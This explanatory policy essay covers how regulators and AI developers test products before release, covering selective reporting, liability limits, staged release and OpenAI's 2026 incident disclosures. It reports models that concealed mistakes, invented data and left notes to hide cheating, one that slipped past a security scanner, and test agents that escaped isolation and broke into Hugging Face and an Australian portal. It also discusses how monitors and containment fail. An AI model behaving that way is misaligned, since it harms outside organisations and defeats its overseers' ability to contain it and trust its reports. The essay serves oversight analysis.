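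Pressure therefore seems to influence decisions, though not always towards refusal. Montazerhodjat and Lo's results are consistent with this. They found the usual 2.5% significance level too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, whereas a regulator driven only by fear of blame would have been too strict for both.

Even without blame, an agency told to protect consumers may be more cautious than society would want because it ignores companies' profits. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows that such an agency may investigate too much or ban products without enough evidence.

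### Testing until a pass

An upper confidence bound is valid only if the regulator sees all the relevant tests. Suppose a developer repeats the 60,000-test programme and reports only a run without failures. A product at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing a single run, a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, and a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. The report would look the same as an honest one, with no failures in 60,000 tests and an upper bound of 1 in 20,000, but the full record of ten completed runs would contain about 30 failures.

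The developer can get the same effect without repeating anything. If three of 60,000 tests fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 7,700. If the developer then decides that faulty test equipment caused all three failures, the bound falls back to 1 in 20,000. Some tests really are faulty, so an outsider can't reject every such exclusion.

Tetenov notes that if one trial loses money on average, so does repeating it until it passes. If approval is worth $1 million and each run costs $120,000, repeated testing would lose money on a break-even product, which would need about $2.4 million of testing before its first pass. But a developer that stops each run at the first failure would spend only about $760,000 and make a profit. Cheaper tests deter developers less and make repetition easier.

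*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) reaches a related conclusion about trials that test several claims at once. If each extra claim adds its full cost, the regulator needs no correction. If the cost is the same however many claims are tested, the regulator should divide the permitted error among them. Dividing it among ten almost free attempts would mean testing each at the 0.5% level, which requires about 106,000 clean tests. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (McCloskey and Michaillat) similarly proposes stricter thresholds to account for researchers who pursue significant results.

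Another repair is to let the developer test for as long as it likes but count every failure against the product. The method resembles the betting scheme described earlier. A score starts at 1, rises by 0.004% with each clean test and falls to a fifth of its value with each failure. A product whose failure rate is at or above break-even has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20. A product that never fails in testing reaches 20 after about 75,000 tests, and each failure adds about 40,000 to the number needed. A product that fails once in 100,000 uses will eventually reach 20, after about 125,000 tests on average.

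*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses such scores to extend Bates and colleagues' contracts to continuing trials. The developer pays a fixed price at the start, so stopping early saves nothing, and can receive rewards at several scores. For a $120,000 entry price, the regulator could grant a licence to earn $1.2 million at a score of 20 and another $6 million at 100. A bad product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of the first reward and a 1 in 100 chance of the second, so its developer can expect to earn at most $120,000 on average from the two.

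### Registration, independent testing and liability

Scores are still unreliable if the developer can hide a bad run and restart the score at 1. To prevent this, pre-registration requires the developer to record the product version, the tests, the definition of failure and the stopping rule before the run begins. Every registered run then counts, including those the developer abandons. Private rehearsals do little harm if the registered run uses fresh cases, and they may lead developers to drop bad products. If the registered run reuses the rehearsal cases, the developer can adjust the product until it passes them, and the result is weak evidence of how the product will perform in real use.

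The regulator may not need to see every result if it can verify how much testing took place. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, keeping results private changes nothing as long as the developer can prove what it discloses and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. If a developer ran 100,000 tests and shows 60,000 clean ones, the regulator has reason to assume the worst about the other 40,000. For software, the regulator could check the amount of testing against a complete log of test runs, if the developer can't run tests outside the log.

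An independent tester can keep the test cases secret and report all the results. This prevents selective reporting only if the developer can't get reports from several testers and publish just the most favourable one. Independent testers may also look for the wrong failures, since they may know less than the developer about where the product is weak.

Getting that knowledge takes resources, and the developer may not want it. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a company can spend resources on finding harm or on making its product succeed. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those whose harm is known, the company gets only a fine for finding harm. Fines and bans that lead to efficient decisions after release therefore remove the company's reason to investigate beforehand. Figueroa and colleagues cite OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a team working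 on long-term risks, never delivered that share, and then disbanded the team.

Liability gives the developer a reason to care about harm it can't hide. If a product fails once in 10,000 uses and is used 10 million times a year, paying $20,000 for every failure would cost the developer $20 million a year. A developer who knew this wouldn't want to sell the product. But liability can also discourage valuable products when the developer pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes that the law should shield activities from liability when they have large benefits to others, and impose liability when those benefits are small.

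### When the developer's losses are capped

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with no other assets earns $10 million from a year's sales and owes $20,000 per failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it keeps $8 million. At 1 in 10,000, it owes $20 million, goes bankrupt and is left with nothing. Releasing the product can therefore only benefit the developer, even if the chance of the lower rate is just 1%. In that case, society's expected loss is about $9.8 million.

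This undermines some of the models more than others. Tetenov's basic result still holds when harm is unlimited, because a developer that knows its product is bad won't pay for a trial. His extension to developers who are unsure also assumes that each improvement in quality adds no more to the developer's profit than the one before. Bankruptcy violates this assumption, because the developer's payoff is zero for every product bad enough to bankrupt it and starts to rise only above that quality. A small chance of disaster then matters a lot to society but hardly at all to the developer.

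Bates and colleagues' contracts have a similar weakness. They still deter a cautious company, but a company that risks other people's money may accept a bet that loses on average. Suppose a trial costs $120,000 and lenders who won't get their money back supply $100,000 of it. The company then risks only $20,000 for a licence worth $120,000 on average. The regulator would have to base the licence on what the company itself can lose. Limiting profit also doesn't limit harm when one failure can injure many people.

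Henry and Ottaviani's basic model leaves out liability, so a cap on the developer's losses doesn't change it. Their ranking does depend on the loss from approving a bad product being known and finite. The gains Xu and colleagues find depend on a stricter limit on losses, since the worst a dose can do in their calibration is waste the money spent on it. If early sales to a few patients could start an epidemic, the harm from partial approval might far exceed the value of the trial.

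Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxing developers for expected harm also falls short, because the regulator can't observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting and use the results to decide on public release. The trial works only if the restricted setting contains the harm. Figueroa and colleagues cite earlier research that found strict authorisation best when harm is likely and fines are limited, because a penalty the company can't pay does little to deter it.

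## Can an AI release be watched and withdrawn in time?

Restricted trials and staged releases protect outsiders only if the restrictions hold and the developer notices when they don't. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because most AI products run on the developer's own servers, where it can record what they do and switch them off. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed several failures that show how much this advantage helps.

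### What each stage lets the developer see and undo

A model can go through five stages, although developers often skip or combine some.

| Stage | What the developer can observe | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Every action, if the monitors are on | It can stop the run and lock the model away |
| Use by its own staff | Real work, by people who can report problems directly | It can return staff to an older model |
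| Selected outside users | A wider range of uses, on agreed terms | It can end access for a small group |
| Paid or general access | Enough use to reveal rare failures, within privacy limits | It can switch the model off, at a cost to everyone who relies on it |
| Published weights | Little beyond what users choose to report | It can stop offering downloads |

At every stage, switching off a model leaves its past actions in place, such as an email it sent or a password it copied.

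OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, halts training automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

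Internal use has caught at least one serious problem. OpenAI found that a new model had got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused internal use and rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions. That model openly described what it was doing, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that other models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training, and that some left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating. Concealment, like under-reporting by users, weakens any stopping rule that counts failures.

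General access brings much more data, but the developer may not be able to use all of it. The misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues published for ChatGPT exclude temporary chats, large business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. They also exclude the coding tool Codex, in which a model edits files and runs commands. OpenAI may monitor that traffic in other ways.

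Google stopped at the third stage in October 2026, when it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only. This limits how many people a failure can reach, and Google can still end the users' access. But companies also restrict access for commercial reasons or because they are short of computing power, so the failure rate Google would accept for a wider release can't be inferred from the restriction alone.

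### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model without contacting the developer. If a serious fault appears, the developer can take down the download page, but it can't find the existing copies, repair them or switch them off. A licence can forbid further use, but only people who respect it will stop. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

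Whether a release can be watched and withdrawn in time can change the decision even when the evidence is the same. In the running example, suppose the true failure rate will become known in a month. Releasing now is then better than waiting if withdrawal causes no loss, but worse if withdrawal is impossible. A developer could therefore be right to offer a model on its own servers today and hold back the weights. It would also get failure data from the hosted service that it wouldn't get from private copies.

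Developers can still stage a release of weights by publishing smaller models first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over about nine months. It could have withheld the larger models after releasing the smaller ones, though it couldn't recall any it had already published. Published weights also let outsiders look for failures, as Angell and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B.

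### Release decisions without a number

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development too. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. "Sufficiently" is a matter of judgement, so two careful people could apply the rule to the same test results and disagree.

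Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 because its tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. As under the upper-bound rule, doubt counted against the product, but the doubt was about what the model could do, not how often it would do harm.

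Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work later that month, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Without an agreed failure rate at which a company should pause, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies faced different risks or were willing to accept different levels of risk.

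In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision shows that poor test results can stop a commercial release. But that explanation doesn't include where the bar was or how far below it the model fell, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the expected harm exceeded the benefit. The delay was probably short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

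OpenAI has also changed what it says about the burden of proof. In 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* emphasised learning from "iterative deployment", which is close to the case for staged release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was leaning towards release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because nobody yet knows how to make such a case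 as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did publish numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use automated graders to count each kind of misbehaviour in those replies.
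4. After the launch, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type of output | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
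| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

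For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially. A developer most needs forecasts for such behaviours, but can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

The timing also limits what the comparison shows. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the launch, and revised them on April 20, after improving its simulation. The researchers hadn't yet looked at the outcomes when they made the revision, so the comparison was a fair test of the method. But it didn't test the forecasts available when the company decided to launch, which also failed to beat the previous model's rates overall.

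Errors of this size matter when the forecast is near break-even. Suppose the developer in the running example forecasts a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the forecast is five times too low, the true rate is the break-even rate. If it is 21 times too low, as OpenAI's worst forecast was, a year's use causes a net loss of $32 million. The registered forecasts were single figures without intervals, so a reader has to judge the likely error from past misses. Williams and colleagues calculate that the largest miss would have been only about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the live product perfectly.

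They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour among about 700,000 real replies and found none. They could expect to detect any kind that occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000, assuming their search catches every kind that appears at least ten times. A kind just below that rate could still cause nearly 300 failures over 10 million uses.

### The test that broke into Hugging Face

The forecasts concern ordinary use after release, but the most serious failure that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The company ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on computers meant to be cut off from the internet. It left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got online and broke into Hugging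 Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for test answers.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from that account and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in a training run reached the internet, and an internal team noticed such access around that time | The warning didn't lead to a wider response |
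| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious scanning, which staff traced to the test | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of a software server | It took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems | It didn't notice |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the break-in | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
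| July 23–29 | | It locked away the models' weights, then found another copy still running |

OpenAI discovered its own role about nine days after the first break-in on July 11. Hugging Face, the victim, had already detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Being able to stop a model quickly is of little use until somebody realises that it needs stopping. At 10 million uses a year, people would use the product in the running example about 250,000 times in nine days, compared with 11 times in 35 seconds.

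OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these tests. The company also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind.

On June 27, people saw the warning and let the test continue, so better monitors wouldn't have corrected that decision. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

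The incident also shows that testing a model instead of releasing it can cause harm. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Suppose the product in the running example fails once in 100,000 uses with its safeguards on, and once in 1,000 with them off. Another 20,000 tests without safeguards would produce about 20 failures. If none of these were contained, they would cost $400,000, more than the $350,000 that the developer expected to gain from a month of testing. A calculation of the value of information should therefore subtract the harm that the tests are expected to cause.

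Williams and colleagues offer a partial solution for coding agents, in which a second AI model imitates the tools and websites that the agent would use. When the second model had enough information about the real systems, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The agent's mistakes in the simulation do no damage outside it, but the simulation may not reproduce undiscovered flaws in real software.

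### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on the day it made the connection. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in the technology publication Information Age. An owner who doesn't know about a breach may leave the flaw open and has no reason to check what was taken. Staged release therefore needs a way to warn outsiders as well as a way to stop the model.

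OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary process that the company introduced in September. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents involved other organisations, so the short deadlines might not have applied. A private warning can reach the affected organisation, which needs it most, sooner than publication would.

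### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the upper-bound rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for errors in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

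If a company applied this approach to the running example, with the break-even rate as its limit, a fivefold margin would require a forecast of 1 in 100,000 or lower. A margin large enough to cover OpenAI's worst miss would require one of 1 in 420,000 or lower. But the code lets the company choose both the limit and the margin, and describe the risk in words instead of numbers.

US state laws focus on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor follows California's approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would require federal testing.

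| Rule | Limit on acceptable risk | What the company must do | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The company chooses it and adds a margin | Judge the risk acceptable before release and explain why to the EU's AI Office | Request restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| California law | None; the company describes its own thresholds | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model | Seek fines for breaking the framework or misleading the public |
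| Senate bill | None | Take part in federal testing before release | Fine a company that releases a model without taking part |

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate or a confidence level. The EU code puts most of the burden on the developer, which both makes the decision to go ahead and must justify it. In California, the state has to show that a company broke its own framework or another duty under the law, not that its model is unsafe. The Senate bill would require companies to supply evidence but doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

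The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. The EU code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of California's reporting categories require physical injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that merely exposes data might be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe.

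### Keeping the strongest models internal

A company that doubts whether it can watch and withdraw a model may prefer to keep it for its own staff. Criminals then can't buy access to it, and the company can shut it down without cutting off customers. The company can also use the model to find and repair software flaws before outsiders have anything as capable. It can still release the model later, whereas it couldn't take back published weights.

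OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping it internal didn't protect Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and gained nothing from it. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards and closer to valuable systems. During the same tests, agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

Internal use can also be large. Williams and colleagues drew on a sample of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, that sample would contain about 12 failures. But staff use a model for a narrower range of tasks than the public does, so a good internal record is limited evidence that a wider release would go well.

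OpenAI now applies some release controls earlier, during training and internal use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before staff could use it, and that the company monitors everything the model does when used internally. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the July incident and held back a larger run until August 28, when it had met new safety and security requirements. These controls make internal use safer only if they contain the model, and the earlier controls failed to do so in July. A company that keeps a dangerous model internal still needs evidence that it can contain the model, and outsiders have fewer ways to check that evidence than they would if they could use the model themselves.
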